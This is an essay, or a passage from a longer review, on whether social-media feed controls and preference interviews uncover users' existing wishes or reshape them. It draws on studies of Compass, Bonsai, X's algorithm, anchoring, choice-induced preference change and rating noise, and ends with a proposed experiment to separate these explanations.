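Feed controls such as Alexandria ask people about values like equality, and there is evidence that questions can change these values too. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that many values are like truisms, in that almost everyone agrees with them and so hardly anyone has had to defend them. If so, people who are asked for their reasons should be unprepared to give them. In the experiments, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed how they rated those values, but only when the researchers had not supplied supporting reasons.

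This fits the poster study, in which giving reasons lowered later satisfaction mainly among women who had taken fewer art courses. Their average score was -0.54 if they had given reasons and 0.21 if they hadn't. For women with more art education, the scores were -0.02 and 0.14. People who know a subject well, or have thought about a value before, probably have reasons that agree with their feelings, while others may have to invent reasons on the spot.

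It is less clear that the new answers are worse. Maio and Olson found that ratings made after the analysis predicted people's related attitudes less well, but only among high self-monitors, who readily adapt their behaviour to the social situation. When other people question a value and end up caring less about it, the reason may simply be that they had never examined it before.

Working out reasons for a value can also make it more resistant to persuasion. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who had prepared a defence of equality were less persuaded by a later message attacking it. An interview that helped someone find good reasons for wanting a more tolerant feed might therefore make that preference more stable than a slider would.

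### When questions help

The type of question seems to matter. Wilson and colleagues stress that their results concern explaining a feeling, and cite studies in which just focusing on the feeling did not disrupt people's attitudes in the same way. They also expect explaining to do little harm when people can easily identify their real reasons, as they probably can for liking a can opener. Asking someone which region counts as "my community" is more like asking why they like a can opener than why they like a Monet. Questions about tone or purpose are riskier, because a person may give a plausible answer that has little to do with what they enjoy.

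Reflection can also improve self-knowledge. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that people who had a chance to reflect on themselves gave self-ratings that were closer to their friends' ratings of them. The benefit depended on the kind of reflection and how long it lasted.

The order of tasks may be just as important. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014) studied preferences for cars and mobile phones with up to 53 aspects. According to *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field*, one task was to look at 30 realistic product profiles and decide which to consider buying. Another was to explain one's rules for choosing in an email to a friend. When people made realistic choices before describing their rules, their descriptions better predicted what they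 would consider one to three weeks later. Describing their preferences too early made people worse at describing them, even after they had practised on real choices.

An interviewer for feeds might therefore do better to show users actual posts first and ask about their preferences after they have sorted some. Popowski and colleagues had every participant write a description before seeing any posts. If the finding about cars and phones carries over to feeds, writing the description first may have made the interview less useful.

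Their participants judged both the description and the resulting posts, so the interview cannot have misled most of them badly about what they would like that day. But they rated the posts minutes after the interview, with their answers still fresh. The women who gave reasons for choosing a poster were at first just as happy with it as the women who gave none, and the difference in satisfaction appeared only weeks later.

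## Living with an adjusted feed over days and weeks

Most experiments on feed controls end within an hour or so, too soon to detect a delayed effect like the one in the poster study. Someone who uses an adjusted feed for longer has time to tire of it, notice what it leaves out, or forget that she adjusted it. The feed also supplies much of what she sees, so it may influence what she asks for next.

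### Prompts between videos

Barua and colleagues built Compass, a browser extension that lets people revise their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts, YouTube's stream of short videos. A user types a title for a preference, such as "Scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model then expands the title into up to five bullet points describing which videos match it.

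The extension compares each upcoming video with these descriptions. When a video clearly matches an "Avoid" preference, Compass removes it. When it clearly matches a "See More" preference, Compass puts a small label beside it. If the match is uncertain, Compass shows the user a question. For example, a user who wanted scientific facts might see a video about human culture, with a question about whether she wants more like it. If she says yes, Compass saves the video as an example and rewrites the bullet points to include culture. Compass also suggests new preferences after she likes or dislikes a video, and periodically summarises what she has been watching.

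YouTube's algorithm can't read these stated preferences, so Compass fakes viewing behaviour that matches them. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, the extension searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself.

### Ten days with Compass

Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a plainer version to seven others. The plainer version also let people write preferences and filtered out what they wanted to avoid, but it never prompted them. It steered YouTube once when someone created a "See More" preference, and again only if the person pressed a button on a separate page. Participants did up to five half-hour sessions on a computer over ten days, for a total of at most two and a half hours of viewing.

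| Measure | Compass | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences created per person | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Refinements per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Watched videos that matched a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Perceived control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

Every difference in the table except the first was statistically significant. Compass users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was significant. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The result for perceived control is the weakest of the significant ones (p = 0.032). Compass also displayed a notice whenever it adjusted the feed, which might have made people feel in control regardless of how well the adjustment worked.

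The software made most of the changes to the feed. Compass ran an average of 21.5 background simulations per person, compared with 5.9 for the plainer version, and inserted 107 videos in total. Compass users' feeds matched their preferences well from the first session, and the share of matching videos then stayed level. For users of the plainer version, that share rose by about six percentage points per session but was still lower at the end.

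The refinements may have improved the feed even though the line stayed level. One Compass user said the feed had become "dramatically better" by the second or third session. The measure could easily have missed such an improvement, because it compared videos with the preference titles but not with the examples people had added. It also counted every video on a chosen topic as wanted, so a feed of ten dull cooking videos would have counted as well matched for someone who asked for cooking.

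### What counts as a refinement

People may refine their feeds because what they want has changed, or because the software misinterpreted what they already wanted. Barua and colleagues recorded what people did each time, which helps to distinguish the two.

| Action | Compass | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a video as a good example | 53 | 0 |
| Marked a video as a bad example | 23 | 0 |
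| Added, edited or deleted a bullet point | 8 | 0 |
| Renamed a preference | 2 | 0 |
| Paused or resumed a preference | 6 | 1 |

Of the 92 refinements Compass users made, 76 were examples, and most of those look like corrections. A person who asks for football and rejects a video about a football video game is probably explaining what she meant all along. But some examples could express new wishes. One user wanted scientific facts and accepted a video about culture. She may always have meant facts of any kind, or she may have just found out that she liked this video, and the record would be the same in either case.

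People changed the wording of a preference only ten times, and five of the eight changes to bullet points were deletions. The language model initially writes the bullet points, so a deletion may well remove something the user never asked for. Pausing a preference is perhaps the clearest sign that someone wants something different, though a person who pauses "Gaming" before an exam may plan to resume it the next week.

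The gap between 11.50 and 0.14 refinements per person is also partly because only Compass let people add examples. Without the examples, Compass users made 16 refinements, or two each, while the other group made one in total. New wishes should show up more clearly in the number of new preferences people created, which was almost the same per person in both groups. The prompts seem mainly to have helped people explain their preferences, with little sign that they made people want more things.

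The feed controls may have affected which things people wanted. Compass users added 18 of their 80 preferences by accepting topics the software suggested in the feed. They turned down or ignored the other 49 suggestions, so they weren't simply accepting whatever appeared.

Compass showed 506 prompts, about 14 per session, and people swiped past 72% of them without answering. They gave usable feedback on a third of the prompts about uncertain matches but only 9% of those about confident ones. The rejection rate fell by about three percentage points per session, which Barua and colleagues attribute to better suggestions. People might also have stopped bothering to object. The share of prompts they swiped past rose by nearly four points per session, although that trend could be due to chance.

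### Wishes that come from the screen

People mostly wrote preferences in response to what they were watching, such as "Malcolm in the Middle" or "Beatles History". Events in their lives prompted other preferences, including "New York Restaurants" and "Champions League". Nearly all of the 154 preferences from both groups were about topics. People wanted more gaming, football and recipes, and less "brainrot", "ragebait" and "AI slop". They rarely wrote about the variety of their feeds, the pace of the videos or their own compulsive use.

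Barua and colleagues think that prompts inside a feed direct people's attention to whatever is on the screen. This is plausible, but people using the plainer version had no prompts and also wrote topics. The format probably contributed. In both versions, people entered a title and a direction, which left no place for a goal such as to stop watching at eleven, and Compass's own suggestions were always topics of two or three words.

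Compass could also reinforce the preferences it records. If a user asks for guitar videos, Compass shows her more of them. Guitars then feature prominently in the summary of her recent viewing, which suggests new preferences based on recurring themes. If she later requests "Guitar pedals", that might reflect a growing interest, or just the number of guitar videos Compass had shown her.

People sometimes hope for this. One participant, whose feed was full of classic rock, doubted that YouTube would ever show him videos about producing electronic music. He asked the extension for them, they appeared, and he called this "a big help". However, he already wanted these videos before the extension supplied them.

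### Tuning, settling and giving up

People can also stop adjusting a feed for different reasons. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) studied 15 Bluesky users who built feeds by describing them in ordinary language. A language model turned each description into a list of sources and a set of statements about which posts to include or limit. Users could edit both and choose how much relevance, recency and popularity counted. The feed appeared in their normal Bluesky app and updated every half hour.

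Participants used the tool for 6 to 25 days, with a median of 11. They built 36 feeds and regenerated them 103 times. Four people kept tuning and thought the effort was worthwhile. Five made few changes because their first feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one.

The number of adjustments is a poor measure of how well a feed suited someone. One participant regenerated a feed only twice but loaded it about 178 times a week, and called it far better than Bluesky's default. Another regenerated feeds 16 times and loaded them about 31 times a week. People might change a feed often because they are enthusiastic about it, because they haven't settled on what they want, or because the tool keeps producing the wrong results.

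One of the six asked for posts from people living nearby and from new accounts that their contacts followed. Bonsai had no data on where people lived and couldn't search their contacts' networks. The participant found the resulting feed overwhelming because every account in it was unfamiliar. They then built a feed about print media and zines, which they enjoyed more. They may have wanted local posts as much as ever and given up on getting them, although in a log of settings this would look like a change of interest from local people to zines.

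Another participant tried to build an improved version of their feed of followed accounts. After using it, they noticed that they engaged most with posts from people they already followed, so they went back to the original feed. They seem to have learned something about their own preferences that a short session might not have revealed.

Some participants left preferences out of their settings. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it would be wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. Another was uneasy about writing explicit rules for which news to see, even though their clicks already had a similar effect. A system that relied only on stated preferences would miss both.

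El Malki and colleagues had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the satisfaction came from better posts. People may also value a feed more because they built it themselves. The tool was reasonably accurate. Annotators judged 70% of a sample of posts relevant to the users' instructions and another 7% to be posts that should have been excluded.

### Fifty-three days with a switch

In the longest of these trials, Slokom and Bellogin (2026, *Beyond Centralization*) ran a film recommender for 53 days with 22 people and 8,807 titles. Participants could switch at any time between recommendations based on their tastes and a more varied list that gave 60% of the weight to genre diversity. They clicked on 65.37% of the taste-based recommendations and 62.07% of the varied ones.

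Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalised recommendations when they have the choice, but the evidence is weak. The study logged 1,867 recommendations. Even if these were split evenly between the two modes, the margin of error on the 3.3-point difference would be about 4.4 points, and repeated clicks by the same 22 people would widen it. The comparison also measures what people clicked after choosing a mode, not how often they chose each one. Someone might click less in the varied list because she switches to it on evenings when nothing appeals to her.

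Participants changed their settings 248 times in total, or about 11 times each, roughly once every five days. Some of those changes were to the display or the explanations. The click rate for standard recommendations stayed between 65% and 67%, while the rate for varied ones declined slightly. The published results don't include data on individuals over time, and a steady average can hide large individual changes, since one person may tire of variety as another begins to enjoy it.

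### Articles people would ideally read

An adjusted feed might also fail to last because people enjoy it less than the old one. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they would ideally want to read.

They first asked 898 people to rate news articles in both ways and trained models to predict each rating from a person's responses to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 posts. The software then recommended one of ten further articles, choosing it by the person's predicted actual preference, by their predicted ideal preference, or at random. The main comparison used the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models would have picked different articles.

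| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People offered an "ideal" article were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service, and on average they rated their recommendations as more helpful than the other group did. But given a choice between the recommended article and one that the researchers would pick at random from the ten, 60% of them chose the random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article regardless of their choice, which let the researchers compare reactions fairly but removed the option of scrolling past.

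An article that fits people's ideals benefits them only if they read it, and a feed full of such articles might drive them back to the default. *Bonsai* cites a long-running test at Twitter in which users on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts per day than other users. A chronological feed isn't designed around anyone's ideals, but the figure suggests how much less people may use a feed when it stops optimising for their clicks. Some users might consider that reduction a success.

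Khambatta and colleagues tested one article in one sitting, so their results are little help in understanding how preferences develop. A person who keeps getting personal finance tips might come to enjoy them, or might decide that her ideal was somebody else's idea of a good reader. Rating how much one would "ideally" like to read something is also quick, and this stated preference may involve no more reflection than a click.

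### What a feed leaves behind

The best evidence that a feed can alter later choices comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. They paid the users to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some were already using that feed, while others had to switch.

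Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and the increase in following was clearest for conservative activists. But people who switched the algorithm off ended up following much the same kinds of accounts as people who kept it on.

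Time on the algorithm also changed people's chronological feeds, which show posts from accounts they have chosen to follow. The researchers captured the feeds of some participants and found that, for people who had switched the algorithm on, the chronological feed contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, an increase of 60%. Feed controls that draw on followed accounts, as MySky does, will carry over the influence of whatever feed the user had before.

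Some of the new follows could be discoveries, such as an activist a person would have followed years ago if she had heard of him. But switching the algorithm on also moved opinions in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, and that shift is harder to explain by discovery alone. The switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. Seven weeks may be long enough to change views on current events but too short to change more settled loyalties.

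The reason switching the algorithm off did so little is less certain. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people had already followed kept the algorithm's influence going. However, the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

Leaving a platform altogether can have a lasting effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with family and friends, watched more television alone and reported greater well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook considerably less and valued it less.

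People who spent four weeks away from Facebook may have discovered that they had never needed it as much as they thought, or the break may have weakened a habit and the desire that went with it. Either way, they learned what having no feed was like. People can't learn that from sliders and written preferences, which only let them compare one version of a feed with another. That may be another reason Compass users wrote so few preferences about how much they watched.

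### People who never open the settings

These findings come from people who used a control because a researcher asked them to, but most users seem to leave such tools alone. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely find feed settings, that motivated users gradually forget to return to them, and that few people on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. In the X study, 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they could select with a single choice.

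That 24% were slightly older than the rest, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). Tools that take more effort probably attract an even more unusual group. Of the 15 Bonsai participants, 14 were academics and five already used custom feeds. Barua and colleagues recruited 15 people through personal connections and paid them $80 each. All but one were aged 18 to 24.

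Studies of willing users could underestimate or overestimate how much feed controls change what people want. People who volunteer to design a feed may arrive with clearer wishes than most, so a menu or an interviewer would influence them less than it would influence a typical user. But they also look at their settings far more often, which gives them more chances to change their minds. If 5 in 100 users ever revise a setting, a study of those five would find a revision rate of 100%.

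People can find a system easy to use without wanting to use it often. Participants in Barua and colleagues' study rated both versions of Compass above 4.7 out of 5 for ease of use. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave Compass an average of 3.62 and the plainer version 3.14, and the difference was not significant.

Without prompts, even paid participants lost track of the controls. Those with the plainer version pressed the button to realign their feeds less than twice each, despite getting far fewer of the videos they had asked for. One forgot the extension existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". Her unchanged settings would have looked like stable preferences in the log.

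## Telling discovery from influence and noise

A log can also show changed settings when nobody's wishes have changed. Before researchers credit a feed control with helping people discover what they want, they need to know how far people would have moved its sliders without any such discovery.

### How far sliders move by chance

The usual measure of noise in people's answers is test-retest reliability, the correlation between two answers by the same people to the same question at different times. Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995), in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, ran a film recommender by email and asked 100 early users to rate the same list of 500 films again six weeks later. Twenty-two replied, but the researchers excluded three whose ratings matched their first set exactly, taking them for copies. The correlation for the other 19 was 0.83. Volunteers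 who rate a list that long twice are probably more careful than most people, so the correlation for people in general may be lower.

Even perfect knowledge of someone's taste would not predict ratings like these exactly. Suppose each rating combines a settled opinion with random error. If a person's two ratings of the same item correlate at 0.83, the opinion itself, which contains no error, correlates with either rating at √0.83, or 0.91. Hill and colleagues treated 0.91 as the upper limit for any recommender. Their own recommender's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62.

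In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had people rate the same films three times. Their ratings typically differed between rounds by 0.56 to 0.82 of a star on a five-star scale. In an ACM RecSys paper, the same researchers and a colleague proposed asking people to re-rate items so that a recommender could remove some of this noise.

Values are vaguer than films, which stay the same between ratings and which people have usually seen. Milton Rokeach, whose survey contributed to Alexandria's library, reported in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973) that when people ranked 18 values twice, some weeks apart, their two rankings typically correlated at around 0.7 to 0.8. The correlation was lower after more than a year. The slider experiments described earlier don't seem to have asked anyone to set the same panel twice from scratch, so 0.7 is a reasonable guess at the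 correlation for a panel of values.

To see what this implies, suppose that the settings of a slider have a standard deviation of 0.5, meaning that they typically lie about half a point from the average. If the reliability is 0.7, the differences between people's first and second settings have a standard deviation of

0.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 0.39.

If the errors are normally distributed, about 52% of sliders will move by more than 0.25 in either direction even though nobody's wishes have changed. That is about ten sliders on a panel of 19, or 40 of Alexandria's 78. With a reliability of 0.83, as for the films, the share is 39%. Real sliders stop at -1 and 1, and many people push them all the way to one end, so the actual distribution of movements would be less smooth.

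The woman who went from (1, 0.4) to (0.3, 1) moved one slider down by 0.7 and the other up by 0.6. On the same assumptions, noise would produce two movements at least that large, in opposite directions, less than once in 200 attempts. But Alexandria's panel contains 3,003 possible pairs of sliders, and a researcher who searched them all would expect to find more than a dozen swaps this large even if the user's wishes had not changed.

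Noise can also look like a trend. If the average setting is 0 and the reliability is 0.7, sliders that people first put at 1 will average 0.7 the next time, because some of them were at 1 only by chance. A study that follows the values people first set high will therefore tend to show a decline, even if people want the same things as before.

A low correlation may also mean that people really did change. Two rounds of answers can't separate change from noise, but three can, by a method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. Noise weakens the correlation between any two rounds equally, while real change builds up over time. If r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃ are the correlations between the three rounds, then

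reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃.

Suppose people's settings correlate at 0.7 from each month to the next. If the first and third months also correlate at 0.7, the formula gives a reliability of 0.7, and noise explains all the movement. If they correlate at only 0.49, the formula gives a reliability of 1, which means that the settings contain no noise and all the movement comes from drifting wishes. The method assumes that the panel is equally reliable every month and that wishes drift randomly, so a steady trend could make the estimate wrong.

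### Numbers that pull answers towards them

Noise mostly cancels out when researchers average many people's answers, so a shift in the same direction across most of a group needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that a number on the screen influenced them. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People were consistent when they saw no prediction. When the screen showed a "predicted" rating that the researchers had set one point above or below the original, the new ratings tended to move toward it.

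Those people were remembering films, but Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested people who had just watched something. In their first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known comedy. Before it began, some read that a recommender system expected them to give it 4.5 out of 5, and others read 1.5. Both predictions were made up. On average, the first group rated the episode 3.48, the second 2.78, and people who saw no prediction 3.22.

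The effect was similar when the prediction appeared after the episode (3.43 against 2.88). A prediction shown then can't have changed how people felt while watching, so it probably influenced the rating as they worked it out. This matters for feed controls because people's answers can change even when what they enjoy doesn't.

Other participants read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Their ratings differed by only 0.25 points (3.08 against 2.83), which was not significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people discount a system they think is unreliable, and they repeat this in the journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). The evidence is weak, however, because each group had about 30 people and the 0.45-point gap between the two effects has a margin of error of nearly 0.7.

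In their last experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown with a real recommender's predicted ratings, many of which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. On average, each point of distortion moved people's ratings by 0.35 points. The effect varied a great deal between people, and the correlation between distortion and rating was 0.87 for one person and slightly negative for another.

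A feed control that suggests settings could look more accurate than it is, because its suggestions influence the settings people choose. Suppose someone would set wisdom to 0.4 if left alone, but the control suggests 0.8. If suggestions pull settings as strongly as they pulled the ratings of jokes, she will choose 0.54. The suggestion was wrong by 0.4, but comparing it with her final setting would show an error of only 0.26.

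An arbitrary number can also influence a whole series of answers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, had 132 people listen to an unpleasant 30-second sound. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, over nine rounds. People who had first been asked about 50 cents wanted an average of 60 cents, and those who had been asked about 10 cents wanted 40. The gap did not shrink over the rounds.

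Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, and in similar proportions, even though the overall level of their answers was arbitrary. In another experiment, the last two digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for a cordless keyboard and a trackball, yet over 95% of them valued the keyboard more than the trackball.

An anchor that raised all of a feed's sliders in proportion would do no harm, because the order of posts would stay the same. But an anchor on just one slider, such as a default position or a worked example, would change the ranking. Asking people to put qualities in order may be safer than asking for numbers. In a third experiment, people ranked the sound among annoyances such as missing a bus, and the anchor had no detectable effect on where they placed it.

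The first number seems to matter most. In a further experiment, 44 people heard three different sounds and answered questions about 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or the reverse. By the third sound, everyone had been asked about all three amounts, but those who started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 for the others. If sliders work the same way, a slider's starting position could influence someone's settings long after she has tried other values.

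The size of these effects is less certain. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the nine-round experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and found a much smaller anchoring effect. The original result is still a useful warning that an anchor can influence even orderly answers, but its effect size is not a sound basis for correcting real settings.

### Liking what one has chosen

A person who adjusts her feed may come to like the result because she chose it. One reason to suspect this is choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Most people did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not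 made. In later experiments by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer that face when they chose again.

Even a user's sincere explanation of why her new settings suit her is weak evidence of discovery. People often can't tell which feed follows their own settings, so many might defend a stranger's settings just as readily.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether choosing something changes how much people like it. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of objects, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating typically rises and the rejected one's falls, which looks as though choosing has changed the preference.

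Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this pattern can appear even when preferences are stable. Suppose that someone really likes a lamp at 7 out of 10 and a clock at 5, but happens to rate both at 6 on the first day. Given a choice between them, she will probably take the lamp because she likes it more, even though her first ratings didn't show it. When she rates them again, her answers will on average be 7 and 5. The lamp has gained a point and the clock has lost one, but she likes each as much as she did before.

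Chen and Risen suggested comparing these people with others who rate everything twice and only then choose. Any change between the second group's ratings must come from noise, because they haven't chosen yet, so researchers can subtract it. Another solution is to have people make a choice that can't reveal their preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) led people to believe they were choosing between holiday destinations when they couldn't see the options, and people still rated the "chosen" destinations higher afterwards. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled experiments with corrected designs and still found an effect of choosing on preferences.

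Choosing probably changes preferences somewhat, but a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the change. The same mistake is easy to make with feeds. If users rate two settings equally, pick one and like it more a week later, they may have grown fond of their choice, or they may have preferred it from the start.

### What discovery would look like

Charles Plott, one of the economists who tried to get rid of the casino reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis (1996). It holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but act on them poorly in unfamiliar situations. With practice, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices come to reflect those preferences. On this view, using feed controls helps people act on preferences they already had, so their later settings match those preferences more closely than their first ones.

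Experience seems to make people's preferences more stable. Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely (1999) looked at which parts of experience do this and pointed to making choices and putting effort into them. But they interpreted this as people constructing stable preferences, and the theory of construction allows for growing stability as easily as Plott's theory does. If a user stops moving her sliders after two weeks, she may have found the right settings or may have got used to the ones she has.

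A fourth experiment by Ariely and colleagues shows that stability can be misleading. Fifty-three people, in groups of six to eight, bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening to the unpleasant sound. The bids within each group drew closer together over nine rounds, as they might if people were learning what the sound was worth to them. But groups that had first considered a payment of 10 cents ended up with an average of 8 cents per sound, while groups that had first considered a dollar ended up with 59 cents. Anyone who had watched only one group would have missed the influence of the starting amount.

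If people are discovering what they want, they should therefore converge from different starting points. If one group starts with a menu that emphasises community and another with a menu that emphasises independence, their settings should become more alike as they gain experience. If each group's settings stabilise but remain different from the other's, the menus probably shaped part of what people say they want. The auctions suggest that such differences can persist even when people know exactly what they are judging.

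Convergence doesn't prove discovery, because an outside influence, such as the most common kind of post on the network, might move everyone towards the same settings. A further test is to have people rate 60 posts before they touch the control, then check how well their settings predict those ratings. If someone's later settings express what she already wanted, they should predict the ratings better than her first settings do. If the control has given her a new preference, her later settings should predict the ratings no better, and perhaps worse.

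Even with this test, researchers can mistake learning about the tool for learning about oneself. Someone who finds that the "Wisdom" slider brings up motivational slogans may adjust it, and her new setting will fit her early ratings better even though she has learned nothing about her own taste. Researchers could check by asking what posts she expects each slider to bring up. If her expectations have changed but her ratings of posts have not, she has learned how the slider works. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) similarly collects people's opinions of films they haven't seen, on the grounds that these beliefs help explain both what people choose and how recommendations affect them.

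### Settings that vary with the occasion

Someone with stable preferences may still need different settings for different occasions. Suppose she wants political news at breakfast (a weight of 0.6) but very little of it at midnight (a weight of -0.4). If a researcher asks her once at each time, her preference will appear to have changed by a full point, and the average of her answers, 0.1, will be wrong for both times.

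Choi and Lee (2026), in *Tasteply*, built a tool for Bluesky around this idea. It groups the posts a user has liked into "attractors", each of which stands for a purpose, such as casual browsing or research for work. The user arranges these on a map and moves a cursor among them. A separate slider controls how much her general taste counts, whatever the occasion. The score of each post is

score = q × gᵞ,

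where q is the post's similarity to the mix of purposes at the cursor, g is its similarity to her general taste, and γ is the setting of the slider. Suppose that one post has q = 0.9 and g = 0.5, and another has q = 0.6 and g = 0.9. With γ at 0, general taste doesn't count and the first post wins by 0.9 to 0.6. With γ at 1, the second wins by 0.54 to 0.45.

Five researchers in human-computer interaction tried the tool for 15 minutes each. One identified a tone they liked on every occasion. Another wanted a niche interest to appear only occasionally during casual browsing, and recalled that after they looked at it briefly on another platform, it kept appearing in unrelated sessions. A third split and regrouped the attractors several times before these matched how the researcher actually used the feed.

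Choi and Lee say that this behaviour confirmed the division into stable and situational preferences. With five participants, it can illustrate the division but not confirm it. The tool had also asked participants to sort their likes this way, so they might have produced tidy groups whether or not they had thought of their feeds like that before. A larger study could test the division by asking people at least twice on each kind of occasion. If a person's breakfast settings agree with one another, and their midnight settings do too, then a difference between breakfast and midnight isn't noise.

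### When the recommender changes instead

The possible causes discussed so far lie in the person, the question or the occasion. The supply of posts can also change, because recommenders learn from what people do. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied an unusually clear case of this on one of China's largest short-video platforms in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it slightly raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder. The change was tiny, since a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

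Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher among users who could receive the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The researchers believe the campaign accidentally retrained the recommender. Before the campaign, the system had shown some people too little celebrity content to estimate whether they liked it. The reminders produced new evidence, which the system used to adjust these people's feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the boosted group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the other group's, the share of anime videos was 2.5% higher, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower.

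To separate changes in the feed from changes in the viewers, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

share of videos played = share recommended × conversion rate,

where the conversion rate compares what people played with what the system offered them. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become keener to play videos of the kinds that celebrity fans like. Conversion rates did rise in almost every category, but not noticeably more in those ones. It was the recommendations that shifted towards categories popular with celebrity fans. Live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, gained no extra viewing, so a general increase in affection for the app is also a less likely explanation.

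This is good evidence that the feed changed, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers inferred that the recommender had updated itself, but could not observe this directly. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than that of games, although one might expect it to gain the most if the recommender had learned that people liked celebrities. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who had started staying up later might have received more gaming videos for that reason alone.

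Either way, a study of feed controls could easily misread such a shift. Suppose a user wants roughly five science posts in every 20. At first the platform offers few, so she sets the science slider to 1. She reads the ones that appear, the platform learns from her behaviour, and soon half her feed is about science, so she turns the slider down to 0.5. In the log, this looks like declining interest in science, although she still wants five posts in 20. Compass creates this kind of feedback deliberately when it steers YouTube's algorithm.

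The other tests would also fail to show that the science reader's wish had stayed the same. Her second setting would be reliable, she could give a good reason for it, and she would prefer the resulting feed in a blind comparison on that day's posts. Only a comparison on the original batch of posts would show that she still wanted the same thing.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

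These explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could test them together. Participants would first set a full panel of values twice, a few days apart, with the values in random order and every slider starting at zero. Differences between the two attempts would show how noisy the settings are. Participants would also rate a fixed set of posts and say what they expected each slider to do.

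The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of two starting menus, such as one that opens with "Collectivism" and one that opens with "Individualism". Within each menu, some people would see their feed re-ordered by their own settings, and others by a stranger's. The second group would see their feed change just as visibly but learn nothing from it about their own choices. A further group would answer the same questions without using the control, so the researchers could estimate how far settings move because of noise, outside events or being asked the questions.

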